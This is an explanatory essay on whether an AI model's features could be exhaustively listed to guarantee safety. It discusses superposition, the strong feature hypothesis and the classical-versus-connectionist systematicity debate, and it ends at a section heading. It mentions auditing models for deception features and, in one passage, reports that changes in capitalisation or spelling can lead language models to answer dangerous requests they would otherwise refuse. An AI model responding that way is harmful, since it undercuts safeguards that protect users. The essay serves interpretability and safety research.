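# Does the classical versus connectionist debate settle whether a model's features can be exhaustively listed?

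## What an enumerative audit is and what it assumes

An enumerative audit is a proposed way of showing that an AI model is safe. Auditors would list every feature (a property or concept that the model represents), judge each one, and conclude from the list that the model will not do certain things, such as deceive its users. The plan comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out piece by piece what goes on inside neural networks. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) call the goal "enumerative safety" and "an ambitious dream" in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

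The difficulty is partly one of engineering and partly a question cognitive scientists have debated since the 1980s, which is whether a system that behaves intelligently must contain separate, reusable parts that stand for things. If a network can do without them, a list of parts may leave out what the auditors wanted to know.

### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number based on the sum, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is good enough, so nobody decides in advance what any particular neuron will respond to.

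The activations of a layer at one moment form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide to interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains this with three neurons. Researchers give a model text about cats in many contexts, average the activations and get, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction". When the activations on new text point in a similar direction, the text probably relates to cats.

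*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features in general as directions of this kind. Each active feature adds its direction, multiplied by how strongly the feature is active, to the layer's activations. The feature can be a complicated function of the input, as long as it contributes to the activations in this simple way. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, gave early evidence for this additive structure. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

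"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. Counting any function of the input as a feature would be too broad, since it would admit "cat plus car" alongside "cat" and "car". Counting only properties that people understand would be too narrow, because a model that predicts how proteins fold may rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. A researcher exploring a network can work with the paper's loose definition, but it is harder for an auditor to use because the definition decides what belongs on the list.

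### More features than neurons

If every feature had its own neuron, an auditor could go through the neurons one at a time. This seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

For example, two neurons give a two-dimensional space, like a sheet of paper, in which each feature is an arrow. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, but five fit if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose the five features are French text, legal language, recipes, computer code and dates. To read how active a feature is, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the two products.

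| Feature | Direction (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Reading when only French is active | Reading when legal language and dates are both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Legal language | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Recipes | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Computer code | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Dates | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0.19 |

When only French is active, legal language and dates each show a reading of 0.31, although neither is present. This false signal is called interference. The network can filter it out with little computation by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only French. In the last column, a legal document full of dates produces the same two activations as faintly French text. Here the filter makes the error worse, because it removes the two true readings and keeps the false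 one.

So the trick is useful only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks with invented data. Each network had to compress a list of feature values x into a smaller number of neurons, h = Wx, and then restore the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W holds the directions, b is an adjustable offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. One test used five features of unequal importance and two neurons. When all five features were always active, the network kept the two most important, with their directions at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. At that level any two given features are both active in about one case in a hundred, so the occasional mistake does little harm.

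*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to the same toy model, with features of equal importance, and compares the number of features the network represents with its number of neurons. As long as the network represents no more features than it has neurons, their directions can all be at right angles. Beyond that number the directions have to overlap, and over a wide middle range the network still leaves some features out. A complete list of its features therefore covers only what the network represents, which can be much less than what is in its data.

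The list can also be very long. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many neurons a layer needs to hold m features, with at most k active at once, so that a weighted sum can read each one. They found that on the order of k² log m neurons is enough and proved that the requirement cannot be much lower. If k stays fixed, doubling the neurons roughly squares the number of features that are sure to fit. This is a result about capacity, and real models may use only a fraction of it, but it means an auditor cannot get a useful upper limit on the length of the list by counting neurons.

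All of this rests on examples in which the experimenters chose the features. In a real model, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers use decomposition methods, chiefly the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. An atom is a direction that such a method returns, whether or not it corresponds to a feature that anyone can name.

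### The proposal

Ordinary testing is badly suited to supporting the promises people want about dangerous behaviour. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average behaviour over a familiar range of inputs, while this promise must hold in the worst case, including on inputs unlike any in the tests. A model can answer a million test questions honestly and still lie in a situation the testers did not imagine.

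Elhage and colleagues had suggested a way round this the year before, in the same paper as the pentagon. A network's possible inputs are practically endless, but its parts are finite, so one could try to make claims about all the parts instead. They wrote of having "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the logician's "for every", and with a complete list of features one could begin to make claims of the form "for every feature in this model, such-and-such holds". They hoped this would help with "unknown unknowns", the dangers that nobody thought to test for. A tester has to think of a danger before writing a test for it, and the hope is that someone reading a complete list would find the troubling feature without having thought of it first.

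Superposition is the obstacle to listing a model's features. Without it, if each feature lined up with a neuron, listing the features would just mean listing the neurons. If the features pointed in other directions but at right angles to each other, we could still find one feature, remove its direction from the activations, and look for the next in what remains. This search fails under superposition because the feature directions overlap. In the pentagon, removing the French direction leaves only the second neuron, where legal language and recipes now point the same way.

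Conversely, anyone who had the full list of directions could, with high probability, unfold the crowded activations into those of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues count any method of listing all the features as a "solution to superposition". Developers could build models that do not use superposition, researchers could find the directions in an ordinary model after training, or the two approaches could be combined. Within a narrow range of text, the features that occur together are often at right angles, which makes local explanations easier. Elhage and colleagues did not consider such explanations sufficient, because a safety claim has to hold over the full range of inputs and outside it as well.

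Those who proposed the audit promised little. Elhage and colleagues thought all three routes feasible for toy models, or where poor performance is acceptable, but wrote that for modern language models they "begin to look very difficult". They also said it was very unclear which of their toy results carry over to real networks. Olah called the idea of enumerating over a complete set of features "vague, highly speculative". He thought there was a significant chance it would not work, and said it depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scale, in networks that may have millions or billions of features. He thought auditors would perhaps need to rule out only "deliberate" failures, but said it was very unclear how to capture that notion. The audit was offered as a direction for research, not a promise, and the interesting question is what would have to be true for it to succeed.

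People who repeat the original proposal tend to leave out that the audit is meant to check how features work together. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that they want to establish something closer to "no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z", where a circuit is a group of features together with the weighted connections through which they act on one another. Checking that a complete list has no "deceptive behaviour" item is not quite what they want, since a model that has to represent the world will have to represent bad behaviour too. For example, it would need to represent lying to follow a crime novel. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, reissued as a paper in 2026, supports their view. The researchers found features for deception, power seeking and dangerous information, but did not think that the mere existence of such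 features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought that a satisfactory analysis would probably need the circuits. A complete list of features is therefore at most a starting point for the audit.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In his 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith tried to state what the plan assumes. Smith worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He begins with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions, and points out that people use the phrase for two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are atoms in its activation space, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority are.

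Smith thinks the evidence for the weak claim is good, because researchers keep finding directions that behave like features. But finding more of them adds little support for the strong claim, because it doesn't show that the model contains nothing else. The audit depends on the strong claim because its conclusion is about everything the model might do.

It also needs what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom stands for a single thing a person can understand by looking at that atom alone. This assumption is separate from geometry. Computer programs often contain a counter that tracks how many times a step has run. A network could use a direction for something like that, and an investigator who knew only which texts activated it might never work out its purpose. The strong linear claim and monosemanticity together imply the strong feature hypothesis, that a large enough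 catalogue of features would describe the whole model.

Smith supposed that most individual researchers had more nuanced views than the strong hypothesis, but argued that it was built into their methods, for instance into the habit of grading a decomposition by how many of its atoms a reader can label. A commenter on the essay objected that no existing technique could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features happen to be unintelligible to humans. Smith replied that a mechanism that plainly does a job in the network but resists description in terms of directions would count against the hypothesis, though someone could always rescue it by making "feature" vaguer. Either possibility is a problem for an auditor, because the list has gaps if the hypothesis is false and is full of items that nobody can judge if the features are unintelligible.

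Reviewing his own essay about a year later, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. His main reason was a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how that feature comes to carry the understanding. This seems a stronger objection to features as an explanation of thought than to features as entries in an audit, since the auditor only needs the feature to be active whenever the model is using the concept. Smith also judged that the strong view had become much less common among interpretability researchers, and *The Story So Far* likewise dates the loss of confidence to 2024 and 2025. But anyone arguing from a list of features to a guarantee about behaviour still has to assume something very like the hypothesis.

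### The five assumptions

Smith's two claims are about what is inside the model. An audit also needs a method that finds everything there and a way to draw conclusions about behaviour from the findings. In total, an audit depends on five assumptions.

- Composition: what the model represents consists of reusable parts.
- Separateness: everything the model knows has a part of its own.
- Completeness: some method can find all the parts.
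- Independence: an auditor can judge each part alone.
- Sufficiency: verdicts on the parts yield a verdict on the model's behaviour.

Some of these assumptions are nearly explicit in the original papers. Elhage and colleagues ask for features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They call this property decomposability and consider it the most important of all. It covers most of the independence assumption. In their footnote about circuits, however, they already express doubt about sufficiency. Separateness is the strong linear claim without the requirement that each feature be a single direction. A network might give every item of knowledge its own part yet store some of those parts in another form. The auditor would then need better tools but could keep the same plan.

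Each assumption can fail separately, with different consequences. If completeness fails, the auditor still has a useful list but doesn't know how much is missing from it. Even with a perfect list, the auditor can't settle anything about the model's behaviour if sufficiency fails. The guarantee requires all five assumptions, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an independent four-in-five chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

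### The quarrel over internal parts

The classical versus connectionist debate bears on composition and separateness. Defenders of classical architecture held that a mind works on representations built out of symbols, by processes that respond to how the symbols are arranged. Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units whose behaviour depends on activation passing along weighted connections. Today's language models are connectionist, and the dispute was largely over what such a network must contain to think. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critics of connectionism, argued in 1988 that the orderly way in which mental abilities come in families requires reusable parts. If they were right, a network that reasons well must have acquired such parts in training, so the auditor is at least looking for something that exists. If a network can reason well without them,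 with its knowledge spread over all its weights, an accurate list could still omit most of that knowledge. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) explicitly connects the debate to current research. It considers whether neural representations have structure beyond a "bag of features", and traces that question back through Fodor and Pylyshyn to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work on early networks. The classical view supports the auditor only in part, though, because it treats the arrangement of the parts as no less important than the parts themselves, and a list does not record arrangement.

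## The argument from systematicity, and whether networks meet it

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that connectionists, like them, believe in internal states that represent the world. Connectionists grant that a network can run a classical system, much as a computer's circuits run a program. Connectionists and classicists disagree about how representations relate to one another. In a connectionist model, the only basic relation between representations is that one can make another more or less active. In a classical model, one representation can also be part of another.

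### Two claims and two machines

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical architecture by two claims. The first is that some representations are simple and others are complex. A complex representation has constituents, which are meaningful parts that are present whenever the whole is, and its meaning depends on what they mean and how they are arranged. The second claim is that processes respond to the form of a representation. A rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works on everything of that form, so it also turns "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" into "A or B or C". They mean both claims literally. The constituents have to correspond to physical structures in the brain, and those structures have to cause the behaviour.

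They illustrate the difference with two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node for "A and B", with connections to a node for A and a node for B. When the "A and B" node becomes active, it activates the node for A. The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape.

Given "A and B", both machines reach the same answer. But the classical machine's tape contains an "A" inside "A and B", while the network's first node has no smaller node inside it. Only the node's label has parts, and changing that label would not affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does. The classical machine can also get C from "C and D" without modification, while the network needs more nodes and connections.

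The point about labels also applies to interpretability. Researchers name an atom by looking at the text that activates it. The reusable words in a name such as "lies about money" are not evidence that the atom has one part for lying and another for money.

### From systematicity to constituents

Linguists already had an argument for constituents. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite brain, which seems possible only if they build sentences out of parts. Connectionists could resist this by denying that the ability is unlimited, since people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore looked for a premise that does not assume an unlimited ability.

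They found one by comparing the way people know a language with the way they might memorise a phrase book. A tourist could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn call this tie between abilities systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

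1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Classical architecture explains it. The two thoughts have the same constituents, and a system that can put them together in one order can put them together in the other.
4. Connectionist architecture does not explain it. A network can have a node for the first thought and none for the second.
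5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of its representations.

The first premise covers more than language. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that no animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle and yet be unable to learn the reverse. The premise also covers reasoning. Nothing in connectionist architecture rules out minds that infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or that draw such inferences only from premises they acquired on a particular day of the week. The third premise also requires that a constituent contribute about the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms don't meet this condition, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

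Critics have mostly attacked the first and fourth premises. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common reactions: that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, and that specialised networks can be more systematic. A simpler way to avoid the fourth premise would be to stipulate that every network with a node for the first thought also has a node for the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only restates what needs explaining. They argue that something must ensure that nature produces only systematic minds, and the only mechanism they knew of was classical architecture.

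Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that connectionism treats mental representations as a list, when they are a set that the mind generates from parts. Any collection of items can be a list, so being on the same list doesn't explain why one item should come with another. If they are right, a classical mind has too many thoughts for anyone to list, and an auditor would have to list the constituents of those thoughts instead.

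The argument leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If they do without structured representations, they cannot explain systematicity, but if they add constituents and processes that respond to structure, the network merely implements a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to the second option, but they think we would then learn from networks about the mechanisms underlying thought and nothing new about thought itself. An auditor doesn't need to know which theory deserves credit for explaining thought, because a network that implements a classical system has the reusable parts that the composition assumption requires.

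### Chalmers's reply

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn analyze a localist network, in which each concept has a single node, and then assert that nothing changes in a distributed network, in which each concept is a pattern across many units. Every network is one or the other, so if the argument were sound, no network could have representations with constituents, not even one that implements a classical system. Everyone agrees that such networks are possible, so the argument must contain a mistake.

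Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who claims to have proved that life is impossible on any planet. When somebody mentions the Earth, she says that she has proved it for all the others. Nothing in her proof set the Earth apart, so any repair that exempts the Earth may well exempt other planets. Similarly, a repair that exempts classical implementations may also exempt other networks that have a different kind of compositional representation.

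He places the mistake in the step from localist to distributed networks, for which he could find no argument. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, thinks this is unfair, because Fodor and Pylyshyn did give a brief argument. They imagined each node in the toy network as a group of units. Nothing guarantees that a network with one group also has the other, so the same problem seems to remain. But Lormand agrees that the step fails, because it assumes that each representation has its own group of units. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are instead different patterns across the same units, any network with the hardware for one has the hardware for the other. The remaining "programming problem" is to make sure the network can produce both patterns, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think it insoluble.

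Superposition involves overlap of this kind, so the argument from the toy network does not apply to a modern language model without changes. But overlap alone does not guarantee systematicity, because a network may have the capacity for a pattern that it never learned to produce.

Chalmers also ran an experiment with 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive versions, using five words for each of the three positions. One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers from which it could restore the words. A second network then learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into those for the passive one. He trained the second network on 75 pairs and tested it on the remaining 50 active sentences. All 50 came out as the correct passives, and the reverse transformation worked equally well.

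A classical program would first take the sentence apart and then reassemble it. Chalmers's second network never extracted "John" or "Michael", and he concluded that it responded to structure without implementing a classical procedure. The test was easy in some respects. The compressing network had already learned all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. That network's training also included 75 of the 125 combinations, so it had almost certainly been trained on every word in the position where it appeared in the test. The experiment shows that such processing is possible, which is enough for a counterexample, but not how far it extends.

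Lormand replied to examples of this general type in an argument directed at the philosopher Tim van Gelder. He compared compressed representations to abbreviations. A system can store its beliefs in a compact form without parts, but to draw conclusions from them it has to expand them again, and the expanded versions have constituents. This seems plausible for his example of planning breakfast from the belief that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar. But turning active sentences into passive ones apparently needs no expansion. Whether serious reasoning needs it depends on the particular network, and the philosophical argument cannot settle that.

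Chalmers thought the dilemma would do connectionism little harm even if it were sound. He argued that a network could implement a classical account of compositionality without implementing a classical account of the mind, because much of the mind, such as perception, motor control, memory and judgments of similarity, has little to do with compositionality. This also matters for an audit, because a model might use tidy constituents to handle sentences and do much of its other work without them.

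### Parts at one level and not at another

Both horns of the dilemma depend on the level of description. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the VAX, a popular computer of the time. At the level of its circuits, electrical activity runs through almost the entire machine at once. At the level of its programs, it operates on separate symbols one step at a time. They used the example to argue that describing neurons does not settle how thought works. But it also implies that someone who examines a system at one level can miss parts that exist at another. This applies to an auditor who reads activations, because activations are one level of description.

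Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a tiny language to distinguish systematic behaviour from an explanation of it. The language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a could be "Ann", b "Bill" and R "sees". The simplest way to build a speaker of this language is probably a lookup table with four entries. Its behaviour would be perfectly systematic, since it would understand "Bill sees Ann" whenever it understood "Ann sees Bill". But if we deleted one entry, the other three would work as before, so the table doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences, as an analysis into two names, a relation and a rule for combining them would.

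They add that the speaker could still be a lookup table inside, which may be the most efficient design for four sentences. The symbolic analysis would then be the right explanation at one level, while a search at the level below would find four unstructured items. Classical systems don't have to be systematic either. For example, adding a rule that only Ann may come first would remove half the sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas claim that a classical system is systematic by default and needs extra machinery to have gaps, while a network needs extra machinery to avoid them.

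The strength of the argument depends partly on how many thoughts a system can have. Lormand imagines an insect with four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Evolution could have given every insect all four, and then we would not need constituents to explain the pattern. This explanation is implausible for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that vary from person to person, and for a language model, which has to handle far more sentences than anyone could put in a table.

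We can tell the two designs apart without looking inside them. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, and hence a hundred sentences. A speaker might know the twenty words and how to combine them, or might know a hundred separate facts. We can find out which by teaching the speaker a new name in a single sentence and checking whether they then understand the other nine sentences with that name. Most modern experiments on networks elaborate on this test.

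### A small network and an artificial language

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made the best-known recent attempt to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had succeeded. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate invented words into rows of coloured discs. In each invented language, four words stand for colours and three stand for operations. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs.

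Lake and Baroni trained their network by meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning. Each training item combined a handful of worked examples from one language with a new string to translate. The weights did not change during testing, so the network had to work out each new language from the examples. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, and the test string combined it with the operations. A system that has separate parts for the colours and the operations should have no difficulty with this. People given the same task needed no such practice. Lake and Baroni described one version of their network as perfectly systematic.

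Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that version. They kept the worked examples from the main evaluation, used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 random test strings, and tried each string with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network translated 51 strings correctly for every pairing, 24 for only some pairings, and 25 for none.

One failure shows how narrow the network's successes could be. The main evaluation used three operations: "thrice" repeats a colour three times, "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "after" swaps what comes before and after it. Suppose blue was the colour that appeared only on its own in the examples. The network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice". But for "red surround blue after blue thrice", where the answer should be three blue discs followed by red, blue, red, it was right for at most 70% of the pairings,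 even if we also accept the answer that comes from grouping the words differently. Shuffling the examples raised this to 86%, although their order should make no difference. The results also depended on which colour appeared only on its own. With the examples in their original order, the network gave the intended answer 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow.

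The network also failed on new rules. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc any number of times within that range, though it did worse towards the upper end. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which leaves the disc unchanged. For rules outside the range, it could not reliably copy an answer already among its examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions on different mixtures of rules. A version that had seen rules with three and five discs, but never four, did not reliably learn rules with four.

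Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found similar problems in Lake and Baroni's own test languages. Apart from the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 languages used combinations of operations that had already occurred among the 100,000 training languages, so good results might be partly due to memory. Even so, the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly in its three worst languages. In the worst, it kept treating the word for "twice" as the word for "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but several clear examples used "thrice" on its own, so the two words could not have meant the same thing.

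Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that some network could behave systematically. As Woydt and colleagues point out, the real challenge to them would be a training method that reliably produced such networks. The failures in the retests are evidence that this method does not do that reliably, but weaker evidence about what people would do. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test their new strings on people, and they acknowledge that people might fail on some of them too, though it is hard to believe that someone who understood "three times" and "five times" would not understand "four times".

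### The more favourable reading

The network in these retests was small and was trained only on coloured discs. Large language models are trained on far broader data. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 reached only 58% on the task in Lake and Baroni's tests, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the figure is a poor guide to how its successors would do.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that modern networks now show the abilities that people once took as evidence of symbols in the mind. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for instance by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They also write computer programs, which are clearly symbolic structures. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. Griffiths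 and colleagues attribute these abilities to scale and to practice, since learning to predict text across many topics may be a kind of meta-learning.

Griffiths and colleagues do not think the gap has closed. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone could still lead language models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests, and they call this behaviour more piecemeal than systematic. These observations date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may handle these examples better. But this kind of gap worries auditors, because a model that refuses a request written normally may comply when it is written in capitals.

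Goodale and Mascarenhas would answer that all this is about behaviour, while the original challenge was to explain why minds are systematic. That is a fair reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, but their own evidence was also behavioural. They observed that people behave systematically and inferred constituents as the only available explanation. If a network behaves in the same way, either it has constituents too or the inference was weaker than it seemed. Griffiths and colleagues similarly conclude that defenders of symbols now need either new kinds of evidence about people or a demonstration that networks produce their behaviour by implementing symbolic systems.

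Their own proposal uses two levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to solve it. Symbols may be the right way to describe the problem, because language, logic and code are symbolic, but the network may approximate the solution by other means. On this view, we could describe a model's task perfectly in terms of reusable parts and still not find those parts in its activations.

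### Looking for the parts inside

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that researchers keep conflating which tasks a model gets right (behavioural systematicity) with whether its internal states have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn described (representational systematicity). Most studies that claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn test only behaviour.

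Behaviour reliably shows how a system works inside only if the task cannot be solved another way. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research. Some animals appeared to understand "same" and "different" because they could match one pair of identical shapes with another, but certain animals were responding to how varied a set of items was, without comparing the items. Tests of language have similar weaknesses. When researchers changed the format of the answers in one popular benchmark without changing their meaning, the same models did much better on sentences with unfamiliar structures. The earlier low scores had evidently reflected something besides systematicity.

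The survey ranks how demanding tests are using three levels of systematicity that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new combinations of words if each word stays in positions it occupied in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside other sentences. Strong systematicity also covers words in positions where the system has never seen them, which Hadley thought was closest to what people do. By this standard, Chalmers's experiment tested weak systematicity, and many current benchmarks don't test much more. Strong systematicity is especially hard to test in large language models because we rarely know what was in their training data, so we can't tell which positions are new.

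This is why Vegner and colleagues want researchers to look inside the models, and they find evidence on both sides. A network trained on the board game Othello appears to have developed an internal model of the game. Researchers have also extracted "function vectors", patterns of activation that make a model perform a particular operation. Griffiths and colleagues describe one for antonyms. When researchers insert it into an unrelated context, the model starts to produce the opposite of each word it receives, even though the text contains no instruction to do so. The vector has the same effect in a new setting, which is good evidence that it is a reusable part. Other work has found vectors that bind entities together, which suggests how a network might combine its parts.

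However, the survey warns that researchers can often read a property from a model's activations even though the model does not use it. In an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, a transformer had to recombine hidden variables to solve a numerical task. The researchers could recover the variables from its activations, but the model did not use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the recovered variables as input. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very accurately, but its internal map included streets that do not exist, and its routes often failed after a forced detour.

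Vegner and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed. Transformers sometimes have systematic representations but often use shortcuts. I think the Kobayashi result is the kind of case that should trouble an auditor most, because a researcher could find the parts, but they did not control the behaviour in the situations where it mattered.

### What a verdict would tell an auditor

Suppose the classicists are right about language models, and a model uses constituents wherever it reasons systematically. The composition assumption would then hold for those abilities. But the argument from systematicity shows only that there must be some constituents. It does not identify them, limit their number, or give any reason to expect each one to be a direction in activation space. Lormand notes that even the "language of thought" hypothesis, the usual form of the classical view, does not require every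 mental symbol to have parts. A mind could fit the hypothesis and still have no complex symbols in its sense of smell or its control of movement.

A perfect list of a classical machine's symbols would also leave out some of what determines its behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that such a machine needs explicit data but not explicit rules. Its entire program can be wired in, and at least some of what determines its behaviour has to be. An auditor could list every symbol that ever appeared in the machine with the tape and find no entry for the rule that turns "P and Q" into "P".

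Suppose the classicists are wrong about these models. If a model is unsystematic, like a phrase book, it might still be possible to list its contents, but the list would be enormous and each verdict would cover very little. Someone who had checked how Lake and Baroni's network used "surround" with green could not assume that it did the same with yellow. If a model is systematic without having separate constituents, as Chalmers thought his second network was, the right decoder could recover the information that the sentence is about John. But the list could not include a separate item for John, because the network would have no such item at the point where it transforms the sentence.

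The evidence so far suggests that networks have reusable parts for some operations and rely on shortcuts for others, possibly within the same model. That is enough to make the search for features worthwhile, but an audit would also have to cover the shortcuts.

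## How parts combine, and what a list of parts leaves out

The composition assumption is that what a model represents consists of reusable parts. A network can store the same information with or without such parts, which affects how long a list of features has to be and what an auditor can learn from it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains both options with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making sixteen coloured shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

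### Three codes for coloured shapes

The simplest code has one neuron for each combination, so red circles have one, red squares have another, and there are sixteen in all. Thorpe called this a local code. It is very flexible, though it seems wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to any selection of combinations, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

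A compositional code has one neuron for every colour and one for every shape, eight in all. A red circle turns on "red" and "circle", and any weight the next layer gives "red" also applies to red squares. But a single neuron in the next layer can no longer make the selection above. Suppose it adds up the weights of the active neurons and responds when the total exceeds a threshold. To respond to black circles and to white triangles, the weights for black, circle, white and triangle must add up to more than twice the threshold. To ignore black triangles and white circles, their sum must be no more than twice the threshold. No weights can meet both conditions, so the network needs another layer.

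A dense code needs only four neurons to represent sixteen coloured shapes, because four on-off neurons can form sixteen patterns. Each coloured shape gets its own pattern, and no neuron stands for red or for circles. A later neuron cannot pick out most colours or shapes with a weighted sum, and the code generally cannot represent something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

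With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the local code needs 1,000 neurons, the compositional code 30 and the dense code 10. An auditor would much prefer the compositional code, since 30 entries would cover all 1,000 objects. Olah likewise thinks composition lets us understand a network through a manageable number of independent features.

Researchers can easily mistake a local code for a compositional one. They often look for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. In the local code, a probe for red would work perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and the other red shapes. But Olah doesn't think we should say this code has a red feature. So a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the network has a reusable part for it.

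### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah thinks that placing these codes on a single scale from local to distributed, as people often do, mixes up two strategies. Composition represents many things by combining a few features. It competes for capacity with superposition, which fits many features into a few neurons.

A network of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the network needs 2^n patterns to tell the combinations apart, so m neurons can represent at most m such features. If only one item is present at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^m items. Ten neurons, for example, can represent ten features that combine freely or 1,024 items that never occur together.

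Real features fall in between. An object usually has one colour and one shape, so the compositional code uses only sixteen of the 256 patterns its eight neurons could form. A network can use the remaining patterns to store other features, or it can represent the same features with fewer neurons. Thorpe also gave an example of this mixture, in which neurons A and B together mean green and neurons D and E together mean square. Each neuron responds to several things, but "A plus B" is still a reusable part that combines with any shape. This kind of superposition, which researchers hope to undo in language models, is compatible with the composition assumption. Undoing a fully dense code would only produce a list of combinations, so that kind of code is incompatible with the assumption.

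### Nine atoms where six would do

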